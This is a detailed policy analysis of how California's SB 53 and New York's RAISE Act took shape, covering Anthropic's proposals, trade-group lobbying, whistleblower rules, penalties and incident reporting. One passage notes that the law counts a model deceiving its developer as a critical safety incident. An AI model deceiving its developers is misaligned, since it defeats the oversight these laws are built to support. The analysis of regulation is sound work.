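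Anthropic proposed to fill this gap indirectly. If a statute made it illegal to lie about compliance, an employee who exposed the lie would be reporting a violation of the law, and existing protections would apply. Legislators would not have to write new employment rules. But this approach protects an employee only if there is a false statement to report. It would not help someone who discovered a serious danger that the framework had failed to anticipate, because the company might still be complying with its framework.

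The two-page proposal would also have required each framework to describe the company's procedures for raising concerns and its protections against retaliation, but the company would again have decided what the procedures were.

SB 53 allows the reporting mechanism Anthropic proposed and adds a more direct one. Under the first, any employee can use the existing Labor Code to report a violation of the act, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The second lets "covered employees" report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. They can take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

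The act also makes it easier for these employees to win a retaliation case. An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. A successful employee can recover legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

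Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. Anthropic's July documents contain none of these details.

Covered employees include only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson or an ordinary programmer who notices a danger must rely on the older law. The enacted definition also excludes contractors, although the Future of Privacy Forum says they are protected. Committee staff pointed out that this leaves out outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

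The trade associations objected to the whole chapter. They told the committee that current law already covered whistleblowing on AI safety, and that protecting only reports of illegal acts gave everyone a clear standard. They considered "specific and substantial danger" too subjective, particularly in research, where experts may disagree about what is risky. Anthropic had not made that argument, but the mechanism it proposed in July would also have tied protection to illegality. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic restated its proposal for a federal law and added that it should be illegal to punish employees who raise concerns about violations. This brought its position closer to the California statute, though it still did not mention dangers that break no rule.

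### Penalties and the right to cure

Anthropic proposed letting an attorney general seek civil penalties for "material violations", but named no amount. SB 53 bases penalties on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A large frontier developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies.

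Anthropic also proposed a 30-day right to cure, which normally lets a company avoid a penalty by fixing a problem within 30 days of being notified. This is sensible for paperwork, because the public loses little if a developer posts a forgotten document late. It makes less sense for safety tests, because if a company releases a model without a promised test and runs the test a month later, users have already been exposed to the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

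SB 53 includes no right to cure. The trade associations asked for at least 60 days to fix violations, twice what Anthropic had suggested, and argued that the state should penalise only material failures, not technical errors. California adopted neither proposal, although the Attorney General can seek a small penalty for a small error or decide not to sue.

### What California added

Anthropic's July documents would not have required developers to report accidents. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public can also submit reports. The trade associations complained that a company might not know all the facts within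 15 days, but SB 53 lets it amend its report later.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Unless a model deceives its developer, an event counts only if somebody has already been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to death or injury.

A large developer must also send the same office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. They are confidential, and the act exempts them, along with incident reports and covered employees' reports, from California's public records law. From 2027 the public will see only annual reports with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents and whistleblowing.

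These duties differ from those Anthropic proposed, which relied on publication so that researchers, governments and customers could all read the same documents. California kept that approach and added private reports to the state. The trade associations worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal this information from the state, and said quarterly reporting was unnecessary.

SB 53 also contains a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster. Wiener had already included the idea in SB 1047, and Anthropic's proposal has nothing like it. The committee's staff explained that universities lack the computing power to study AI at the scale of the large developers. The act creates a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, not build it, and to report by 1 January 2027. This part of the act takes effect only if the state provides money.

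Some of the additions help developers. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following federal rules that the state has accepted as at least as strict. Neither provision appears in Anthropic's July documents, although a single national standard would have addressed the same concern about conflicting rules.

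### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments that raised the revenue threshold and four days before the Assembly passed the bill. By then the bill had nearly all the features described above. Anthropic said it still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on any. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" the company associated with SB 1047.

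The announcement lists incident reporting, confidential summaries of internal risks and whistleblower protections among the bill's achievements, although Anthropic had not proposed them in that form in July. Anthropic cited its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards as evidence that the bill would formalise existing practice. These support the claim for the safety framework and the transparency report, but not for the duty to report incidents to the state, for which California still had to set up a mechanism.

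Anthropic also argued that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, whereas the law would require every covered developer to disclose. This is a plausible public benefit, but Anthropic would also gain if its rivals had to pay for such programmes, as it already did.

Anthropic named three shortcomings in SB 53. It accepted a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point but thought it might miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. Addressing each of these could have increased the burden on developers, including Anthropic. The company did not complain that the bill lacked a certificate of compliance or a right to cure, the two requests from July that California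 had left out. Its letter to the Legislature, as printed by the committee, omits the three criticisms and says only that no major legislation is perfect.

The criticisms apply to Anthropic's July proposal to different degrees. In it, Anthropic had already suggested using evaluation results to decide which developers to cover, and had asked for system cards to describe testing procedures. But it asked only for periodic review of the thresholds and did not say that regulators should have the power to change them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer, but the 5 September amendments replaced that power with advice from the Department of Technology. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the removal of that power. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposed a lower computing threshold but still suggested only that a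 capability threshold "may make sense" in time.

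## Who else shaped SB 53, and what did its opponents remove?

Most of the ideas in SB 53 are older than Anthropic's 2025 blueprint. Senator Wiener had put many of them into SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the experts Newsom then appointed supplied arguments for others. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53 and defended it in the Legislature. Trade associations opposed it, and in its last weeks the bill lost several of its strictest provisions.

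### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letters

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

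That prohibition is the biggest difference from SB 53. SB 53 makes a large developer explain how it decides whether a model is safe enough. Under SB 1047, the state could have gone to court to argue that the developer had decided wrongly.

The older bill would also have required outside audits, and required companies that run large computing clusters to check whether their customers intended to train a covered model. A first offence could have brought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and a repeat offence up to 30 per cent. For a model whose computing cost $200 million, those maximums would be $20 million and $60 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

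An early version of SB 1047, analysed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to review developers' annual certification reports. A California Assembly committee then proposed to put the division under a new Board of Frontier Models, let it update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and require third-party audits from 2028. A year later, the same committee added audits to SB 53.

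On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, and sent Wiener a copy. The company promised to support the bill if the Legislature made all the changes listed in the letter. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought that nobody yet knew enough to set standards for those precautions. Its own leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

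Anthropic proposed instead that developers be required to publish a safety protocol, without the state prescribing its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly to make sure that developers published their protocols, followed them and told the truth about them. If a flaw in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal. It reasoned that a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from planning an attack on a laptop, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

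The Appropriations Committee amended the bill about three weeks later. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quotes Wiener as saying he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". The Los Angeles Times (2024) also reported him saying that the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now roughly halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. The company thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain.

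The table compares the main requests in Anthropic's July 2024 letter with what happened to them in each bill.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Partly adopted: another state agency took over some of its powers | Adopted |
| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Partly adopted: state guidance not binding, but audits mandatory | Adopted |
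| Limit enforcement before any harm | Partly adopted: the Attorney General could still seek injunctions | Largely adopted |
| Tie liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the protocol | Adopted | Left out |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Left out | Adopted, with 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protection | Left out | Adopted |
| Protect only reports of false statements or non-compliance | Left out | Left out |
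| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Left out | Adopted |

The middle column is better evidence of company influence than anything in the record of SB 53. Anthropic made specific requests in writing, the committee changed the bill within weeks, and Wiener, the bill's author, publicly gave the company some of the credit. But Wiener still needed votes, which gave him a reason to advertise his concessions, and other companies had probably asked for some of the same things.

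The right-hand column is weaker evidence, because Wiener started SB 53 from a much narrower plan. Customer checks, for example, make little sense in a disclosure bill, so they could be missing without any lobbying. Still, in 2025 Anthropic got several things that the Legislature had refused it in 2024, and lost the one it had called its core. In its August letter, the company had warned that if the law required only transparency, developers could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It suggested stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules as harder incentives. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework but does not make it liable for writing a poor one. Anthropic did not ask for that liability in its 2025 blueprint either. The parts of Anthropic's 2024 plan that survived were those that burdened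 developers least.

### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. In a letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. It accepted state legislation on deepfakes or bias in hiring. It also supported federal bills, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing and another to widen access to research resources. As OpenAI described them, neither would have imposed safety duties on developers.

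Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right. OpenAI objected to giving the state's Attorney General and the new board responsibility for safety protocols, but only because they were state bodies, and it suggested no changes to the protocols or any other clause.

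Members of Congress from California were making similar arguments, and some had already urged Newsom to veto the bill. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that although the latest amendments had added flexibility and clarity, substantial problems remained.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. In his veto message he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He objected instead that the bill singled out the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also thought legislators had not based it on enough evidence about how AI was developing.

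SB 53 addresses the complaint about evidence, because Wiener could point to the experts' report, but it does little to address the others. It still selects models by computing power, without regard to the setting in which people use them, and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, which is an even worse measure of danger than computing power. Trade associations quoted the veto message on this point when they opposed SB 53, but Newsom signed the bill. The lighter duties may have mattered more to him than the scope, or he may have trusted a bill that followed his own experts' advice.

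### The governor's working group

Newsom gave the job to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join the company as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. The appointment is relevant to judging the group's independence, though it does not show that Anthropic influenced the report, which he had already finished.

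The group took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published its final report in June. It did not endorse any bill. Its main recommendations, as the Assembly committee's staff quoted them, were:

- Developers should disclose the risks of their models, what they do to reduce them, and how they justify their decisions about safety.
- The state should combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.
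- Whistleblower protection could extend to dangers that break no law.
- Outsiders should assess the risks too, because developers can only disclose what they know.
- Legislators should be able to change the thresholds, and even replace the measures, as the technology develops.

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that SB 53 incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" of the report. In September, after the last amendments, it said the bill incorporated "some" of the report's provisions and recommendations. The final law follows the group's advice closely on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblowing, but only weakly on changing thresholds. It leaves independent assessment to the companies.

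Both sides cited the report to support their positions. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53". The trade associations cited it to argue that the bill should focus on a model's capabilities instead of its developer's size, and that detailed disclosure could help attackers. The experts had raised both concerns, so the associations quoted them fairly. Citing the report gave a demand some authority, but did not show that the experts would have preferred that version of the bill.

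### The sponsors

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action had the closest formal connection to SB 53 of any outside organisations. Which clauses they drafted is not public, but the Secure AI Project told legislators in July where it thought the provisions came from. It traced the safety framework, transparency report, incident reporting and whistleblower protection to four recommendations from the working group. It said some subjects the framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and the internal use of models, directly mirrored the working group's report, and others resembled parts of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose.

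The sponsors also cited the companies' own conduct in arguing for the bill. The Secure AI Project described the framework as in line with promises that developers had already made, and called the bill's demands on large companies "minimal" compared with their voluntary efforts. Sponsors trying to win votes have good reason to make a bill sound modest, and the duty to report incidents to the state was new. Still, these advocates of regulation described the bill in terms close to those Anthropic later used in its letter of support, and both treated existing company practice as the starting point for the law.

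The dates contradict part of the sponsors' account. When the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, the experts had not finished their report, but the bill already protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The July committee analysis still carried the old subject line, which listed only CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers. The final report could be the source of the disclosure and incident-reporting duties, which Wiener added afterwards, but not of the original whistleblower chapter.

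### Tracing three provisions

Published safety frameworks began as company practice. The earliest known example is Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, and SB 1047 was the first California bill to require something similar. Two months before Anthropic wrote to Wicks, sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish such documents. In its letter, Anthropic added a legal design in which the state requires a protocol without prescribing its contents. It also asked that developers publish a redacted version and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing documents with a state agency.

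SB 53 had all these features by 8 July 2025, one day after Anthropic published its blueprint, so the blueprint is unlikely to be the source of the July text. If the design came from Anthropic, the 2024 letter is a more plausible source, since Wiener had received it a year earlier. He could also have taken the publication rule from SB 1047, whose final version would have made redacted records public.

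SB 53's duty to report incidents was already in SB 1047, which set a deadline of 72 hours. Anthropic asked for 15 days, arguing that a shorter deadline would distract people responding to an incident. The Legislature refused in 2024, but the July 2025 text of SB 53 allowed 15 days. New York's legislators, who were working on a similar bill at the time, chose 72 hours.

The shared 15-day deadline is useful evidence of Anthropic's influence, because California could have picked almost any other number, but it isn't conclusive. The EU's AI Act, which became law before Anthropic wrote its letter, also generally gives providers of high-risk AI systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident. Committee staff compared California's deadline with New York's but did not explain where California's came from. Anthropic is a plausible source of the deadline, and the working group is the likely source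 of the rule that members of the public can also submit reports.

Whistleblower protection is the part of SB 53 least connected to company proposals. SB 1047 would have added rules for AI developers to the state's existing protections, and the working group then supplied the argument for covering dangers that break no law. In 2024, Anthropic had instead wanted to protect only employees who reported false statements about a protocol or failure to follow it, warning that broader wording could encourage leaks of intellectual property. It also wanted to exclude contractors, saying the bill's language might cover anyone from data labellers to food vendors. SB 53 protects reports of danger despite the first objection, but it no longer covered contractors by the time Newsom signed it.

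### What the bill lost between July and September

On 16 July 2025 the Assembly committee made SB 53 considerably stricter, with Wiener's agreement. It added annual audits from 2030 and a scale of penalties, lowered the number of casualties that counted as catastrophic from 100 to 50, and required developers to warn an appropriate authority of imminent danger within 24 hours. The staff compared letting developers check themselves to letting students grade their own exams. Many of the strict provisions, including some that Wiener had written himself, were gone by the amendments of 5 September. The committee's staff attributed the removals to opposition concerns.

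The opponents on record were trade groups. In July, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The Insights Association and a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless the Legislature amended it. By September, the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation had joined the opponents.

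No frontier developer registered as an opponent in either month. OpenAI instead made its case in an August letter to Newsom. Trade associations can also argue for companies that prefer not to do so under their own names, which makes it hard to tell which member wanted what. The CalChamber coalition's July letter contains one hint that its members disagreed. Under a heading about "competing viewpoints in industry", the coalition warned legislators not to grant competitive advantages, but did not say to whom.

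| Subject | SB 53 after 16 July 2025 | SB 53 after 5 September 2025 | Earlier written objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | No published objection to this clause |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million for any violation | CalChamber coalition wanted enforcement only for material failures |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | CalChamber coalition; Anthropic in 2024 |
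| Definition of a large developer | Attorney General can change it | Department of Technology advises the Legislature | CalChamber coalition |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries sent to the state | CalChamber coalition objected to detailed disclosure generally |
| Critical safety incidents | Include any theft of model weights and the first crossing of a danger threshold | Mostly events that have already caused harm | CalChamber coalition called the definition vague |
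| Transparency report | Full results, and the reasons for releasing the model | Summaries of assessments and results | CalChamber coalition wanted a high-level summary |
| False statements | Prohibited without an exception for honest mistakes | Reasonable good-faith statements excused | CalChamber coalition wanted proof of intent |

The coalition's influence is clearest in the exemptions. In July it suggested that the law leave out publicly available information, federal operations and harms to which a model did not materially contribute, and the September text exempts all three. It also suggested leaving out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but the text still covers extortion, theft and cyberattacks. The exemption for federal operations could also have come from Anthropic, which asked in 2024 for an exemption covering American military and intelligence operations.

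The headline figures oversimplify the reduction in penalties. The July version had three levels. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, could cost up to $10,000, but the developer had 30 days to correct its first one without penalty. A violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both, could cost $100,000. One that was both could cost $1 million the first time and $10 million after that.

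In September, the Legislature replaced all three penalty levels with a single maximum of $1 million and told courts to consider severity. This lowered the maximum for a developer that knowingly endangers people more than once, but left the maximum for a first offence of that kind unchanged. The maximum for a late document rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and the Legislature removed the 30-day grace period. The CalChamber coalition complained that the state could now impose a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", though a court would be unlikely to go that far. Anthropic had proposed a 30-day right to cure nine days before the committee added the grace period, but 30 days is a common choice and the staff did not cite the company on this point.

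No published letter explains why the audit clause was removed from SB 53. The coalition's July objections predate the clause, and the parts of its September letter that the committee printed do not mention audits. Commenters on the working group's draft had worried that there were too few qualified auditors, but the 2030 start date was meant to address that. In 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that third-party auditors could help keep regulation adaptable, but it disliked SB 1047's provision for a state agency to set binding requirements for them. The governor's office may also have wanted the audits removed, since Newsom had already vetoed one bill that contained them. Audits reappeared in the state bills of 2026.

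The Attorney General's power to redefine a large developer had already been limited in July. He could not extend the definition to smaller or less advanced companies without a new statute, even if he decided that they posed a substantial catastrophic risk. The coalition complained about this imbalance and about giving such authority to an official without technical expertise. Its objection to delegating a major policy decision is reasonable, and some legislators may have shared it. Replacing the power with advice met that objection but left the law harder to update than the working group had recommended. Anthropic criticised the September 2025 text for this, but in 2024 it had asked only that the state be able to raise the thresholds, which would have reduced the number of models covered.

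The September text also lacks two smaller disclosure requirements from the July bill. Developers would have had to explain why they decided to release each model, a clause that the Secure AI Project traced to a sentence in the experts' report about justifying safety decisions. They would also have had to disclose whether they could shut down their own models in an emergency, a much weaker version of SB 1047's requirement that they be able to do so.

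### What the opponents did not get

The opponents had much more success changing how much developers must disclose than changing which developers the law covers. The Legislature kept its coverage test, which is based on computing power and revenue. The CalChamber coalition also failed to win broader redactions or more time to investigate incidents before reporting them.

The Chamber of Progress weakened its case against SB 53 by attacking a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. SB 1047 had used that threshold, but the July 2025 text of SB 53 counted only computing operations.

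The law also kept several of the committee's July additions, including the lower casualty figure, the 24-hour warning, the duty to disclose danger thresholds, the anonymised annual reports and the ban on false statements about compliance with a framework. The 8 July text had prohibited false statements only about catastrophic risk and how a developer managed it, and the committee added statements about compliance eight days later. Anthropic's blueprint had mainly targeted this kind of false statement, so it may have prompted the addition. But Anthropic had also asked for a similar rule in its 2024 letter, and the staff listed the change among routine clarifications without naming a source.

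At the September hearing, Wiener and Encode's Adam Billen described negotiations with the governor's administration. Their account is compatible with the staff's statement about opposition concerns, because Newsom's office could have taken up the trade groups' complaints. If there was a bargain, though, the recorded opponents were not part of it. They kept their positions, and the Senate, which had unanimously passed the much narrower May version, divided over the final text. Wiener kept a framework that the state could enforce, and the sponsors continued to support the bill without the audits.

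## How did New York's RAISE Act come to resemble California's law?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025. It was stricter than California's SB 53 because it would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Six months later, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's. The bill's sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, won back some of what her proposal removed. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is mostly SB 53, with a shorter reporting deadline, higher penalties for repeat offenders and a new state office.

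New York's procedure gives the governor unusual power over the wording of bills. Months can pass before a bill formally reaches her. She then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She can also sign on condition that legislators pass a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that changes the law on agreed terms. Hochul often does this, as the lawyers Berman and Oberfield explain in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025).

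The RAISE Act reached Hochul more than two months after Newsom signed SB 53. If she had decided in July, she would have had no California statute to copy. On 19 December she signed the June bill on the understanding that legislators would replace it. They introduced the replacement on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported that she signed it on 27 March.

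### The three texts

The June bill is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The governor's proposal is known through two news articles. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) describes a draft its reporters saw, and Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* relies on two people who had reviewed the draft. The second-to-last column follows the chapter amendment published by the New York State Senate.

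| Subject | Legislature's bill, June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Law after the 2026 amendment | Where the final rule came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | SB 53 |
| Releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No ban | No ban | SB 53, which has no ban |
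| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | SB 53 for the first violation, negotiation for the rest |
| Outside audits | None | None | None, but developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | SB 53 |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty reported | Published summaries of risk assessments and results | SB 53 |
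| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | June bill |
| What counts as an incident | Includes events that show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly harm that has already occurred | Mostly harm that has already occurred | SB 53 |
| State office | None; reports go to the Attorney General and the homeland security division | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Negotiation |

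The amendment repeals the entire June text and adopts California's definitions, its ten subjects for a safety framework, and even its legislative finding about industry best practice. The two states' drafters would not have written so much identical wording independently.

Adopting California's text made New York's bill weaker overall but stricter in several places. The June bill defined a disaster as critical if it caused at least 100 casualties, whereas the amended act defines a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50. The June bill prohibited only false statements that a company made knowingly, whereas the amended act also prohibits careless ones, as SB 53 does. The amended act also adds three duties from SB 53: a report with each new model, a warning of imminent danger within 24 hours, and regular summaries of risks from using models internally.

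### What vanished

The largest loss was the June bill's ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model as well as its release to others, except for training, testing and legal compliance. A company could therefore have broken the ban by using a dangerous model internally. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction ordering the company to stop, but the amended act provides only for civil penalties. Under the amended act, a developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports honestly can release a model even if the state considers the release reckless.

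The June bill also required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against unreasonable risk, and to keep test results while a model was in use and for five years afterward. The Attorney General could have seen the safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. These provisions would have let the state check a company's judgement instead of relying on the company's summary.

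The change from computing cost to revenue reduced some developers' duties and extended the law to others. As City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) pointed out, many advanced developers raise large sums from investors while earning little. These firms now have only the lighter duties, as they do in California. The law now covers a company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a sufficiently large model for $60 million, which the June bill would not have covered. Such cases will become more common as computing prices fall.

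A clause on knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also disappeared. The June bill treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing had cost more than $5 million. Lapowsky reported that the clause was meant to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one of her sources complained that the governor's draft "just let China off the hook." Removing the clause probably mattered less than that, because the June bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A firm whose only frontier model was distilled for $6 million would have had no duties under the bill.

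### What stayed stricter than California

New York kept the legislature's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours begin when a developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone the report by prolonging its investigation. This wording comes almost unchanged from the June bill.

The sponsors got a faster reporting deadline than California's, but New York now uses SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The June bill also covered the theft of a model's weights, the failure of critical safety controls and unauthorised use, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The faster deadline therefore applies to far fewer events, which makes it a less valuable concession than it appears.

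City & State reported two further changes to the wording. Developers must explain how they "handle" risks, instead of how they "approach" them as in the governor's draft, and must do so "in detail". These words may help the Attorney General argue that a vague framework breaks the law, but the company still decides what measures its framework contains.

The new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, is a more substantial addition. The developers pay for it in proportionate shares. Every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. Late or false filings can cost $1,000 a day. The act sets no safety conditions for filing, so the system registers developers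 rather than licensing them.

The office can also make rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only advise legislators about the definitions. According to the amendment's Assembly version, the office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more, for example by providing information after an incident or sending their frameworks to the state. Such rules could restore some of the disclosure requirements in the June bill. The provision doesn't mention safety standards or bans on release. A smaller difference is that developers in both states can propose another schedule for their quarterly summaries of internal risk, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

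California remains stricter on whistleblowers. Its law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and New York's has no equivalent.

### Who wanted California's text

Trade groups had first tried to stop the bill. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025), NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied unsuccessfully against it before the legislature voted, and by November technology groups were pressing Hochul to reject it. Lapowsky reported that the network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta focused their lobbying spending on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

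Once California had enacted SB 53, opponents of the RAISE Act could ask New York for a similar law, not just a veto. Axios reported in December that AI companies and start-ups were urging New York to mirror SB 53 more closely. Julie Samuels, who heads the trade group Tech:NYC, told City & State that if New York adopted a similar framework, "we've just created a national standard". Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

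Opponents and supporters of the bill both raised money for Governor Hochul. The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, held fundraisers for her. Bores held one that raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky. The Prospect's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill to raise as much as possible from each side, but her spokeswoman, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran advertisements attacking the RAISE Act and Bores, who was running for Congress.

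The accounts by Axios, City & State and Lapowsky don't name OpenAI or Anthropic itself among those pressing Hochul. This is weak evidence that the two companies stayed out, because Axios refers to "AI companies" without naming them. Both had argued publicly for national rules over a patchwork of state ones. That general position favours matching laws but doesn't show which of New York's clauses they wanted removed.

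One of Hochul's two reasons for the change was that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as she wrote in her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote. The bill did use words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" without explaining them, so a company could not have known in advance what risk a court would find unreasonable. But Hochul could have asked legislators to define the terms. California's text avoids the problem by letting each developer write its own standard.

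Hochul's second reason was uniformity. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her saying the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

The bill's sponsors blamed the industry for the rewrite but claimed the final deal as a victory over it. Bores attributed Hochul's proposal to pressure from Big Tech, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Gounardes told City & State that technology and venture capital interests had been "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us", and that New York now had the strongest law in the country. Bores argued that they had "moved it beyond SB 53" and shown that California's law was only a first step.

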